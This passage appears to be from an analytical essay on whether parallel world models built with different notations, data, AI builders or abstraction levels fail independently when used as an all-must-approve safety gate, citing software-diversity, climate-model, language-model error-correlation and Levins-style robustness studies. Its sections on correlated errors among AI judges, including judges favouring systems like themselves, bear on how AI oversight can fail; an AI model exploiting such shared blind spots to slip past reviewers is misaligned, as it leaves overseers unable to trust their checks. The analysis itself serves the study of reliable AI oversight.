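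Two projects that built the same aircraft instrument 17 years apart also used different programming languages, though many other things changed between them. The instrument estimates a vehicle's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which may be broken. The 20 NASA programs from 1985 were in Pascal, and the 34 that student teams in Hong Kong wrote in 2002 were in C. Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005), in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, sorted the related faults in the C programs into 15 types and found five of them in the Pascal programs as well. Both sets of programmers got the display wrong, failed to initialise variables and misread the specification in the same place. Eleven of the Pascal teams and four of the C teams forgot to trim the sensor readings to 12 bits.

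The later teams worked from a corrected specification, had different schooling and were twice as large, so the drop from eleven to four can't be credited to the language. But the five recurring types of error are notable because they appeared despite differences in country, decade, team size and language.

The six-language project at UCLA ought to be the strongest test of whether different languages reduce shared errors, but it can't settle the question because the group never published failure rates. Bishop reports that two of the 93 faults found in the six programs were common to more than one version. One came from illegible text and the other from a team's failure to act on a change to the specification, so another language wouldn't have prevented either.

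### Different notations for the specification

A specification is closer to a world model than a program is, because its writer decides what the system should do before anyone decides how. John Kelly ran an experiment that varied the notation of specifications too. Programmers wrote 18 programs from three specifications, one in English, one in a design language called PDL and one in OBJ, a formal algebraic language. Knight and Leveson report failure rates on 100 test inputs of 27 per cent for a single program and 20 per cent for three together. Three independent programs that each failed 27 per cent of the time would lose a majority vote about 18 per cent of the time.

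The programs failed almost independently, but van der Meulen and Revilla saw the same in poor programs regardless of language. Knight and Leveson add that Kelly may have picked his inputs to be difficult. Their summary also gives no separate figure for groups that shared a specification, so we can't tell what the notations contributed.

Littlewood and Strigini reviewed this experiment and several others with diverse specification languages. The programs did tolerate some faults, but the reviewers found no clear reason to expect much more benefit than separate development alone would give. Their best evidence to the contrary is an anecdote from 1992. Programs written from one of several equivalent formal specifications tended to share design details that the other programs lacked, and the investigators couldn't trace the reason. The notation evidently influenced the designs, but nobody measured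 whether it also led to different failures.

Bishop prefers one good notation. Fairly formal specifications reduced the faults caused by gaps and ambiguities, but two specifications in different notations might not mean the same thing. Such a mismatch matters less for world models, because two models of the reactor are allowed to differ, and under the all-must-approve rule a disagreement only blocks a plan.

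### Feldt's 435 brake controllers

These comparisons all involve one or two differences between builders. *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions* (Feldt, 1998) examines whether more differences reduce shared failures further. A theorem of Littlewood and Miller implies that they should when each method is a series of yes-or-no decisions and the manager has no reason to prefer either option in any of them. Under these conditions, the more decisions two methods differ on, the less often their versions should fail together.

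Feldt could not hire hundreds of programmers, so he used genetic programming, in which a computer generates many programs, tests them, discards the worst and makes new ones by swapping parts between the best. The programs controlled the braking of aircraft that catch a cable on the runway as they land. Each program set the brake pressure every 10 metres and had to stop the aircraft near 275 metres without letting it overrun, snapping the cable or hurting the pilot.

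Feldt varied seven settings of the search. Some concerned testing, such as whether the practice landings were evenly spaced or random. Others come closer to a change of formalism because they changed what a program could use: the previous brake pressure or the elapsed time and drum speed, the sine function or the exponential, "if" statements or none. He left out settings he knew produced bad programs. Changing at most two settings at a time gave 29 methods. He evolved 15 programs with each method and ran all 435 on the same 10,000 simulated landings.

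On average, two programs from the same method failed together on 5.09 per cent of landings, compared with 4.82 per cent for programs from methods one setting apart and 4.76 per cent for methods two settings apart. The averages fall in the order the theorem predicts, and the differences between the three groups were statistically significant but very small. The rate for two programs from the same method ranged from 3.71 to 6.36 per cent depending on the method, a range eight times as wide as the whole gain from forcing diversity. The best single method, at 3.71 per cent, had a lower rate than the best pair of methods one setting apart, at 3.79 per cent.

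Feldt also checked a stricter version of the ordering, in which every pair of methods that differ more does better than every pair that differ less. It failed in all 42 comparisons. He attributes this to the assumption of indifference, since the methods were never equally good. A manager who knows nothing about the methods can still rely on the averages, but no theorem covers a manager who has learned from past projects which settings work.

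Part of the small gain may be an artefact of the calculation. Feldt seems to have estimated each method's difficulty function from its 15 programs and then squared it, which pairs each program with itself one time in 15. If the typical controller failed on about 9 per cent of landings, this self-pairing alone would account for the drop from 5.09 to 4.82. The further drop from 4.82 to 4.76 doesn't have this problem, but it is only about 1 per cent.

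This experiment doesn't settle whether formalisms matter, for two reasons. First, its controllers were bad, and van der Meulen and Revilla found that language made no difference when programs were bad. (Feldt's own earlier study suggests the reverse, since the settings that gave the best programs produced less diversity.) More importantly, a genetic search hasn't learned from textbooks. It doesn't leave out the impurity because a textbook did, and having to list modes can't remind it of a jacket. The experiment therefore can't show whether a formalism would prompt a person or a language model to include something they would otherwise omit.

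Feldt's design would carry over well, though. It used a simulator that supplied the right answers and many builders that were easy to run. To estimate both difficulty functions directly, someone could give a few hundred AI agents the documents for a simulated reactor with a few hidden dangers, ask half of them for differential equations and half for hybrid automata, and count how many agents in each half get each plan wrong. The earlier studies of AI-written programs came close but varied the programming language, not the formalism.

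### A different quantity

Safety engineers have generally put more faith in changing what a system measures than in changing its notation. The US nuclear regulator's 1996 guidance, as the National Academies quote it, assumed that two digital systems were diverse enough if they did different jobs, even if they shared a programming language and a vendor. A different language counted only when combined with different hardware, functions, signals and design teams. Littlewood and Strigini likewise consider two versions, one in C and one in assembler, much less valuable than two channels that work on different principles.

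The standard example is a reactor shutdown system in which one channel acts on temperature and the other on pressure. Littlewood and colleagues accept that this kind of diversity is an effective way to make a system more reliable, but argue that it doesn't justify assuming the channels fail independently. Some temperature readings will be harder to handle than others, as will some pressure readings, and the difficult readings will probably coincide more often than by chance.

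Copying this for world models, with builder A predicting the temperature in the vessel and builder B predicting the pressure, would lose much of the protection, because it comes from the gauge. In a closed vessel, hotter contents mean higher pressure, so a real pressure gauge responds to the heat of the side reaction even if nobody knows about the impurity. While the plan is still on paper, there is no gauge to read, and B's model has to calculate the pressure from the reactions B knows about. If B doesn't know about the side reaction, the predicted pressure will be wrong for the same reason as A's predicted temperature.

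## Do different data and different AI builders change the errors?

Measurements can't test a plan that hasn't been carried out, but past measurements can shape the model used to judge it. Builders fit world models to records of what a system has done and fill the gaps with what they already believe about it. Two builders can end up with the same error from either source, but giving them different data can only help with errors that come from the records.

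### Two halves of one logbook

Suppose the jacket now removes 8 kilowatts per degree, and the plant has often run steadily at 320 kilowatts, which holds the contents at 65 °C, but the thermometer reads 3 degrees low. Builder A gets the log entries from odd-numbered days and builder B gets those from even-numbered days, so they share no entries.

Single readings scatter by about 2 °C, so each builder's average of 100 readings has a random error of about 0.2 °C. The two random errors are independent, but both averages come out near 62 °C. Each builder divides 320 kilowatts by 37 degrees and concludes that the jacket removes about 8.65 kilowatts per degree. Both models therefore predict 69 °C for a plan that releases 380 kilowatts, and both approve it, although the contents would reach 72.5 °C. More days of records would reduce the 0.2-degree random errors but not the 3-degree error that both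 averages share.

An instrument that works on a different principle can remove the shared bias. Suppose B works out past temperatures from the pressure gauge. If the results are right to within a degree, B's figure for the jacket lies between 7.8 and 8.2. B's model then predicts between 71 and 74 °C for the same plan, so B blocks it. B loses this protection if a technician calibrated the gauge against the thermometer, because both instruments then have the same 3-degree error.

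Software engineers use the term "data diversity" differently. *Software Diversity and Fault-Tolerance*, by Rodriguez Retamosa and Saadatmand, describes it as running copies of one program on different inputs that should give the same result. This helps when only certain input values trigger a fault, but it wouldn't correct readings from an inaccurate thermometer.

### What the builders already believe

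Suppose both builders now have perfect instruments and five years of records, during which scale steadily reduced the jacket's cooling from 10 to 8 kilowatts per degree. Both sets of records show the decline, but both builders assume that the cooling rate is constant and don't look for a change. Each averages over the whole period and gets 9. Both models then predict 67 °C for the 380-kilowatt plan, and the plan is approved under both.

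Enough data will outweigh a mistaken belief about a number. If a builder gives the manufacturer's figure of 10 the same weight as one measurement of 8, the estimate is 9 after one such measurement and 8.2 after ten. Beliefs about what belongs in the model are harder to correct with data. If the model has no term for the side reaction, fitting it to ten times as many records won't add one, because fitting only adjusts some other coefficient to account for the extra heat.

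AI builders bring beliefs too, and different AI systems seem to bring similar ones. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from fifteen language models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. An AI builder faces much the same task when it needs a cooling rate that nobody has measured. They split the error of each answer into a part common to all of that model's answers to the question and a part specific to that answer. The common part accounted for 91 per cent of the variance in the typical language model.

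Averaging cancels only the errors that answers don't share. Averaging thirty answers from the same language model gave an error only 1.7 per cent smaller than that of a single answer. If the answers had scattered around the truth, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 per cent. All fifteen language models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, and after allowing for this pattern, the errors of two different models still had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7. These models were fairly small, so the figures may not hold for the strongest ones.

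### How many models an ensemble is worth

A single number can express how much a shared error costs. Take *N* models whose errors all have variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two models. To find the variance of the average error, add up the variances and covariances of all the errors and divide by *N*². There are *N* variances, each σ², and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, each ρσ² on average, so

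Var(average) = [*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²] / *N*² = σ² × (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) / *N*

The average of *M* independent models would have variance σ²/*M*. Setting the two equal and solving for *M* gives the effective number of models:

*N*eff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from Leslie Kish's 1960s work on survey samples, and *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives it the same way for yes-or-no votes.

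Five models whose errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent models. If each of the five typically misses the reactor's temperature by 3 °C, their average misses by about 2.3 °C, compared with 1.3 °C for five independent models. This effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 2 here, however many models the owner adds.

*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) describes a similar real case in which five language models voted on software packages and their votes were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations. That number was calculated from the votes, so agreement on correct answers also made the models look redundant. A calculation from their errors alone might well give a higher number.

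The effective number describes an average, while the all-must-approve rule doesn't average anything. For a gate, it is better to use the correlation directly. If each model misses a fraction *p* of unsafe plans, the covariance between two models' misses is ρ*p*(1 − *p*), so

P(both miss) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

Dividing by *p* gives the chance that the second model misses a plan the first missed, which is *p* + ρ(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5, that is 52.5 per cent. The second model removes 47.5 per cent of the dangerous errors, whereas an independent one would remove 95 per cent.

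Correlation also doesn't measure an error that is the same in every situation. If five models all predict temperatures 3 degrees too low on average and their remaining errors are uncorrelated, ρ is zero and the formula counts them as five independent models. Anyone who uses the effective number needs to check for a shared offset separately.

### Climate models and their ancestors

Climate models are probably the closest thing to parallel world models that scientists have studied at length. Separate institutions build mathematical models of the same physical system without a common specification, and researchers can check the results against observations.

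However, the builders of climate models sometimes share ideas and code. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, grouped climate models by how similar their simulated temperature and rainfall were. Models from the same institution grouped closely together, as did models with versions of the same atmospheric component and successive versions of one model. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013), in a follow-up also called *Climate model genealogy*, examined the next generation. The new models matched observations better and the poorest models were gone, but most were strongly tied to their predecessors, and some shared ideas and code with other models.

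Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, tried to count how many independent climate models there were. They compared 24 models with observations of 35 quantities, such as rainfall and surface temperature, from 1979 to 1999, and mapped each model's errors for each quantity. The average correlation between two models' error maps was roughly 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the quantity.

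Pennell and Reichler then removed the error pattern common to all 24 models from each map and estimated how much independent information was left. Two methods gave 9 and 7.5 effective models. When they left the common pattern in, the second method gave only 3 to 4. The larger figures call for caution because they exclude the common error, which still affects a gate.

The figure of 3 to 4 is high compared with the previous formula, the one for averages. The second method uses the eigenvalues of the table of correlations. When all the correlations are equal, it gives *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ²), which is always higher because ρ is squared. With correlations of 0.2 to 0.6, 24 climate models count as between 4.3 and 1.6 under the formula for averages.

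Pennell and Reichler tested whether shared ancestry explained the models' similar errors. Nine pairs of models had strongly similar errors, and in every pair the two models came from the same centre or shared code. But removing six of these related models raised the effective number of models by less than 10 per cent. Most of the similarity was therefore between models from different centres, whose builders used similar resolutions, numerical methods and simplified formulas for processes such as cloud formation. A rule against copying code wouldn't have changed much, but a rule requiring different simplifications might have reduced the shared errors.

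These results are about the average climate of the recent past, and Pennell and Reichler acknowledge that success there may be weak evidence of how well a model predicts trends. In the same way, two models of a reactor might make similar errors on ordinary days but different ones in an emergency, or the reverse.

### The same wrong answer from different companies

Language models also descend from earlier models, though outsiders can't always trace which ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards on which many language models had answered the same multiple-choice questions. HuggingFace's covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. This avoids treating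 two accurate models as similar just because they are both usually right.

When both models in a pair were wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On HuggingFace the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Part of this excess agreement comes from the questions themselves, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

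Kim and colleagues then used regression to find what made pairs more alike. The table gives each factor's effect, in percentage points, on how often both gave the same wrong answer.

| What the two language models have in common | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | not available |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

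On Helm, which includes the large commercial systems, accuracy mattered about six times as much for shared errors as having the same developer. A manager who picked the best system from each of several companies would therefore lose more diversity by choosing the best systems than they gained by using different companies. Models from different companies can also make the same errors. One language model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two.

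They also had 20 language models score how well resumes fitted job descriptions. The errors of two typical models from different developers, measured against human scores, had a correlation of about 0.65. This task is closer to a world model's because the answer is a number, but the human scores are subjective. If the person who scored a resume was too harsh, every model would appear to err in the same direction.

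Agreement on a wrong answer matters only indirectly for a gate that returns "safe" or "unsafe", because two wrong verdicts on the same plan are always the same. The gate's reliability depends on how often both verdicts are wrong. But agreement on wrong answers reveals shared misconceptions, and two builders who arrive at the same wrong cooling rate will build models that fail on exactly the same plans.

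### Better systems, more similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found, using a different measure, that language models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Raw agreement is misleading because two independent systems that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on at least 81 per cent of questions simply by both being right. Their measure therefore divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. For safe-or-unsafe verdicts, two such systems would agree 82 per cent of the time by chance, so if they actually agreed 91 per cent of the time, the score would be (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

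They also found that language models used as judges gave higher marks to systems that resembled them, even after controlling for the systems' accuracy. An AI reviewer might therefore favour the reactor model that shares its mistakes.

More recent systems show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI judges decide which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The errors of ten judges based on five weaker open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.21. Strong judges' errors were about as correlated across companies (0.42) as within the same company (0.40).

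The table applies the formula to several groups of language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence followed from another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models on forecasting questions.

| Group | Average error correlation | Effective number | Limit, however many are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open-weight judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
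| Nine judges from seven model families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Thirty answers from different language models (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.59 | 1.65 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini as forecasters (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

In Kohli's data, all nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9 per cent of those unanimous answers were wrong. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Here "wrong" means that the judges disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and some of the sentences were ambiguous. But across three data sets, human annotators counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges by the same measure, while the language models counted as 2.2 to 2.5.

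People also look more diverse in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites typical error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. None of these figures measures how much a person's errors overlap with a language model's, so they are only a weak reason to make one of the reactor's builders human.

A rule that requires every model to approve can still gain something from using many language models, even when they tend to fail together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), systems that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 systems was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, worse than the best single system at 90.5 per cent. But at least one system was right on 98.4 per cent. All 15 were wrong on the rest, or one question in 62. If the systems had erred independently, all 15 would have been wrong less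 than once in 32,000 questions, even if each had been wrong half the time.

Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of strong and weak judges. This suggests that a gate could miss fewer errors by pairing a strong judge with a weak one instead of a second strong one. Two strong judges that are each wrong 8 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.56, are both wrong about 4.8 per cent of the time. If one of them is paired with a weak judge that is wrong 34 per cent of the time, both are wrong roughly 3.6 per cent of the time. The serious drawback is that the weak judge might also block a third of the safe plans.

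### Is it really common training?

Language models may make the same mistakes because they learned from the same text, but these studies don't prove it. Fortuna and Bertalanič list the questions themselves and errors in the answer key as other possible causes. An error in the answer key looks like a mistake that every system makes, and such errors account for a growing share of the systems' apparent mistakes as the systems improve. This could explain some of the link between accuracy and correlation. However, the common error barely changed when Fortuna and Bertalanič removed the questions with suspect answers.

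Hossain and colleagues tested whether training on human preferences causes models to share errors. When they trained three open-weight models further in this way, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Kohli found that item difficulty accounted for only a small part of the gap between his panel and an independent one.

Language models may choose the same wrong answer on a multiple-choice test without sharing a false belief. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) examined 24 language models and found that the largest pattern in their errors, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. That pattern depended mostly on one small model, so it can't explain why the strongest systems make the same errors.

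Some pairs of language models are more independent than others, and it may be possible to identify the more independent pairs in advance. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected open-ended writing from 38 systems and measured how much smaller a compression program could make two systems' texts together than separately. Texts that are constructed in similar ways compress better together. They then gave the same systems ten unrelated sets of test questions. The most alike pairs scored 0.167 on a chance-corrected measure of giving the same wrong answer, while the least alike scored 0.086. Differences in the texts' meaning did not separate the pairs in this way.

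This could help a manager choose two AI builders for the reactor without an oracle. But the effect was modest, and clear on only four of the ten test sets. Even the least similar pairs gave the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. This fits the result from the contest programs, where mixing language models gave less than half the gain that independence would have.

### Different data for builders with common training

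Nearly all of these experimenters gave every language model the same question and no data to fit, so their results are mostly about beliefs. A builder of world models has both beliefs and data, so we split the variance of each builder's error into a part from data and a part from belief. We assume that two copies of one AI system have identical beliefs, and that the beliefs of two different systems have a correlation of 0.6, about the figure for the Fermi questions. We also assume that different data have unrelated errors, as readings from two instruments would. We made up the relative sizes of the two parts.

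| Two builders | Effective number if belief causes half the variance | If belief causes nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|
| Same AI system, same data | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Different AI systems, same data | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| Same AI system, different data | 1.33 | 1.05 |
| Different AI systems, different data | 1.54 | 1.30 |

Giving two models different data helps more when the data are the main source of error, as with the faulty thermometer. When the main source is beliefs from training, different data do almost nothing for two copies of one system, because both copies have the same training. Even a pair with different data and different builders counts as well under two independent models.

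The agents that all set the same mass about 1 per cent too low when fitting physical systems had the same data and probably much the same training, so we can't tell from that result whether the data or the training caused the error. An experimenter could find out by running all four combinations in the table on a simulated system.

Different data can change a belief if they contradict it and the builder notices. Suppose B's data include heat measurements on real deliveries, some containing the impurity, and this cuts B's chance of leaving out the side reaction from 0.9 to 0.3. The chance that both builders leave it out then falls from 81 to 27 per cent. Giving each builder a random half of the plant's ordinary records would have left it at 81 per cent. A manager should therefore choose data that can reveal the danger, not simply data that are different.

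AI builders may be poor at noticing errors. One agent, for example, kept defending its wrong equation for gas deposition. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model is also more likely to adopt a wrong answer from an outside source if that answer matches an error it already leans towards. A handbook's clean-jacket figure, for instance, might persuade an AI builder more easily than a measurement that contradicts it.

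A second set of data may therefore be most useful for testing the models, rather than for building one of them. One new experiment was enough to expose the error shared by the eight models with the wrong mass.

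## Do different levels of abstraction change the errors?

A model's abstraction level determines which quantities it contains, and measurements can correct only those quantities. A model that gives a whole reactor one temperature cannot represent a hot spot, however much data is available. A model that divides the reactor into cells can represent hot spots, but it makes other errors.

### The pocket beside the feed pipe

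Suppose the stirrer leaves a pocket of poorly mixed liquid beside the feed pipe. The pocket holds a tenth of the vessel's contents, and a quarter of the reaction takes place there. It loses 10 kilowatts to the rest of the liquid for every degree it is warmer, and the jacket cools only the liquid outside the pocket.

When the reaction releases 400 kilowatts and the jacket is clean, the rest of the contents settle at 65 °C. The pocket must shed 100 kilowatts, so it settles 100/10 = 10 degrees higher, at 75 °C. The average is 66 °C, so a model with a single temperature would show this plan as within the limit, although a tenth of the contents is over it.

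A model with cells can represent the pocket, but its builder has to supply a figure for how fast heat moves between cells. That rate depends on the stirrer and on how thick the liquid is, and the plant may never have measured it. A builder who takes 25 kilowatts per degree from a handbook will predict 69 °C in the pocket and approve the same plan. A model with a few dozen cells needs dozens of these figures, and any of them could be wrong.

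Detailed models are also slow. Suppose one run takes ten minutes, so a computer finishes 144 runs a day. If a dangerous combination of events occurs in one run in 10,000, a day of runs has about a 1.4 per cent chance of including it. A single-temperature model that takes a thousandth of a second per run would finish 100,000 runs in under two minutes, and the combination would occur in about ten of them.

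Levins (1966, *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*) thought that a faithful model of several interacting species might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Computers of the time couldn't solve the equations, and he doubted that anyone could interpret the solution.

The two levels have different weak spots, which is the goal of forcing diversity. Whether a pair of models benefits from this depends on where the second model comes from.

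### Sound abstraction

Engineers who verify software and hardware often simplify a detailed model in a way that can't hide a danger. A coarse model is a *sound abstraction* of a detailed one if it allows everything that the detailed model allows. To make this exact, let α be the rule that turns each detailed state *s* into a coarse state α(*s*), for example by dropping the temperatures of individual cells. Two conditions must hold:

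- If the detailed model can go from *s* to *s*′, the coarse model can go from α(*s*) to α(*s*′).
- If *s* is unsafe, the coarse model counts α(*s*) as unsafe.

If the detailed model could reach an unsafe state, the coarse model could follow it step by step and reach an unsafe state too. A proof that the coarse model never does so therefore also covers the detailed model. The reverse isn't true, because the coarse model usually allows some things that the detailed one rules out.

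The single-temperature model fails the second condition, since it turns a vessel with a pocket at 75 °C into a safe-looking 65 °C. A builder can repair it by adding an allowance for the pocket. Suppose the detailed model puts the heat flow out of the pocket at 25 kilowatts per degree when the stirrer is slow and 50 when it is fast. The coarse model drops the stirrer's speed, so it must always assume 25. For a plan that releases *Q* kilowatts, its highest temperature is

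25 + *Q*/10 + *Q*/100

At 400 kilowatts this gives 69 °C, and the plan passes. At 420 kilowatts with fast stirring, the detailed model predicts 69.1 °C and the coarse one 71.2 °C. If the detailed model is right, the coarse one raises a false alarm.

Soundness is a relationship between the two models, however, and doesn't guarantee that either matches the plant. If the pocket really loses only 10 kilowatts per degree, the 400-kilowatt plan takes it to 75 °C while both models' predictions stay below 70 °C. A sound coarse model passes a plan only if the detailed model would pass it too, so any unsafe plan it passes would also pass the detailed one. Requiring both models to approve a plan therefore gives the same verdicts as using the coarse model alone, and the detailed model adds no protection.

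The coarse model may still block a plan that the detailed one wrongly passes. It would block the 420-kilowatt plan, for example, which really reaches 77.5 °C. But that is only because it is more pessimistic, and adding a safety margin to the detailed model could do the same. Deriving a coarse model is worthwhile when the detailed one is too slow to check every case, but it doesn't provide an independent check. Dalrymple and colleagues' level 4 avoids part of the problem because it requires a proof of soundness relative to physics itself, but a builder who starts from physics still needs a figure for the stirring.

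### Two levels, built separately

The coarse model provides a second opinion only if builder B makes it from separate evidence. Suppose scale has cut the jacket's cooling to 8 kilowatts per degree. Builder A divides the vessel into cells and has correctly measured the heat flow out of the pocket at 10 kilowatts per degree, but uses the manufacturer's figure for the jacket, which is also 10. Builder B uses one temperature for the whole vessel and fits the model to recent thermometer readings from the main body of liquid, which gives the correct figure of 8 for the jacket.

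| Plan | A predicts | B predicts | Actual highest temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 kW, no reaction in the pocket | 65 °C | 75 °C | 75 °C |
| 320 kW, half the reaction in the pocket | 73 °C | 65 °C | 81 °C |
| 320 kW, a quarter of the reaction in the pocket | 65 °C | 65 °C | 73 °C |

B's model blocks the first plan and A's model blocks the second. Both models allow the third, because each contains only one of the two dangers and neither danger is enough by itself. Worse, the two models predict exactly the same temperature. Anyone who compared them would probably be reassured that two builders with different methods and data agreed.

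### Levins's independent lies

Since Levins's paper, philosophers of science have disputed whether such agreement should reassure anyone. He argued that no model can be general, realistic and precise at once, so every usable model contains false simplifications, and it is often unclear whether a result comes from the biology or from one of those simplifications. Levins, who wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," proposed treating the same problem with several models that simplify differently but share one biological assumption. If they all give a similar result, it probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

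One of his examples is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to use a broad range of conditions. He reached it with three models. The first had a few distinct habitats, the second had a continuous range of them, and the third tracked the inheritance of a single gene. The first two ignored genetics, so the third removed an assumption they shared.

Levins also gave an example of agreement that misleads. Two models, one of a single species and one of many predators and prey, both implied that populations with a higher growth rate *r* have a smaller average size. But in both models *r* also sets how fast an overcrowded population crashes, which nobody intended when defining it. Take the equation for a single species with carrying capacity *K* and add predators that remove a fraction *p* of the population:

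d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(*K* − *x*)/*K* − *px*

Setting this to zero gives a steady population of *K*(1 − *p*/*r*), which rises with *r*, reversing the earlier result. The two original models agreed because they shared a quirk.

In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Orzack and Sober (1993) attacked Levins's method itself. According to Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2005), they distinguished three situations: we know that at least one of the models is true, we know that all of them are false, or we don't know whether any is true. Agreement among the models guarantees a true result only if at least one of them is true. Since Levins's method is meant for models that are all false, they concluded that it provides no evidence.

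Levins replied that they had misread him. Modellers use observation when they choose the shared core and again when they test the predictions, so he never meant agreement among models to replace evidence.

Orzack and Sober's condition is stricter than a gate needs. Every model of the reactor is false in some respect, but the all-must-approve rule only needs one of them to give the right verdict on the plan in question. Orzack and Sober's point still applies to each verdict, because if both models might be wrong about a plan, their agreement doesn't guarantee that it is safe.

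Weisberg defends a narrower version of Levins's method, using models of predators and prey. In the simplest one, the ratio of the average number of predators to the average number of prey is *rb*/*m*, where *r* is the growth rate of the prey, *m* is the death rate of the predators and *b* is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. A pesticide that harms both species lowers *r* and raises *m*, so the ratio falls and prey become relatively more common. This stays true if the modeller limits the number of prey or how much a predator can eat. By contrast, the simple model's endless regular cycles disappear once prey numbers are limited.

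Weisberg would then look for the structure that the models share and conclude that the result follows if this structure is present and nothing else interferes. Someone still has to show that the real system has the structure, and he recommends empirical investigation as the most reliable way to do that.

### Are the lies independent?

Kuorikoski and colleagues (2010) argued that models that make different false assumptions for mathematical convenience produce roughly independent results, so each new model that agrees should raise our confidence. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, rejects this. She contrasts models with bathroom scales. If scales from several manufacturers all show 300 pounds, they are unlikely to share a fault, and a real weight of 300 pounds would explain the agreement. A weight causes a scale's reading, but nothing similar links the world to a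 model's output. That is especially true of the reactor, where the models judge a plan before anyone has carried it out.

Harris also points out that models with a common core can't be independent in the way the argument requires. Once we learn that one model gives a result, we expect another with the same core to give it too, whether or not the result is true. She credits Schupbach with the related objection that if a result is false, finding that one model gives it anyway makes us suspect that the others will too. She considers this objection weaker because it relies on the models also sharing unrealistic assumptions.

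Schupbach's objection matters more for a gate. The false result is "this plan is safe", and his question becomes how likely the second model is to pass an unsafe plan that the first has passed. This is the probability of coincident failure, and it depends on what the two models share.

Levins's argument therefore requires that the simplifications really differ and that the shared core is either sound or tested separately. Models at two levels of abstraction usually meet the first requirement, but the second is harder to meet. If both builders assume that only the intended reaction takes place, dividing the vessel into cells shows the distribution of the known heat in more detail but doesn't add the heat of the side reaction. Both models then agree on a wrong answer for every plan in which the impurity matters.

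### An epidemic at two levels

*Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Diffusion* (Rahmandad and Sterman, 2008) measures how much results can differ between two levels of abstraction. It models the same imaginary epidemic with differential equations and with an agent-based model, which simulates each person separately. In both, people move from susceptible to exposed, then infected, then removed (recovered or dead).

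The equations track only the sizes of these four groups and assume that anyone can meet anyone. Exposed people make 4 contacts a day, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing on the disease, and infected people make 1.25, each with a 6 per cent chance. Each stage lasts 15 days on average, so a new case infects an average of 4 × 0.05 × 15 + 1.25 × 0.06 × 15 = 4.125 others when everyone else is susceptible.

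The agent-based model used the same figures for 200 people, two of them exposed at the start. Rahmandad and Sterman linked the people in five ways, ranging from a network in which everyone is linked to everyone else to a ring in which each person meets only the five neighbours on either side. In one version of each network people were otherwise identical, and in another some had more contacts than others. They ran each of the ten combinations 1,000 times.

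They also tested a policy of reducing contacts as cases rise, down to 15 per cent of normal. The table shows averages. People differ in their contacts in every row except the second.

| Model | Day of peak | Infected at peak | Ever infected | Ever infected, with fewer contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 48 | 27% | 98% | 19% |
| Everyone linked, identical people | 50 | 29% | 97% | 22% |
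| Everyone linked | 45 | 27% | 90% | 25% |
| Random links | 50 | 25% | 86% | 20% |
| A few people with very many links | 44 | 24% | 80% | 25% |
| Mostly neighbours, a few distant links | 84 | 17% | 83% | 12% |
| Ring | 75 | 9% | 51% | 10% |

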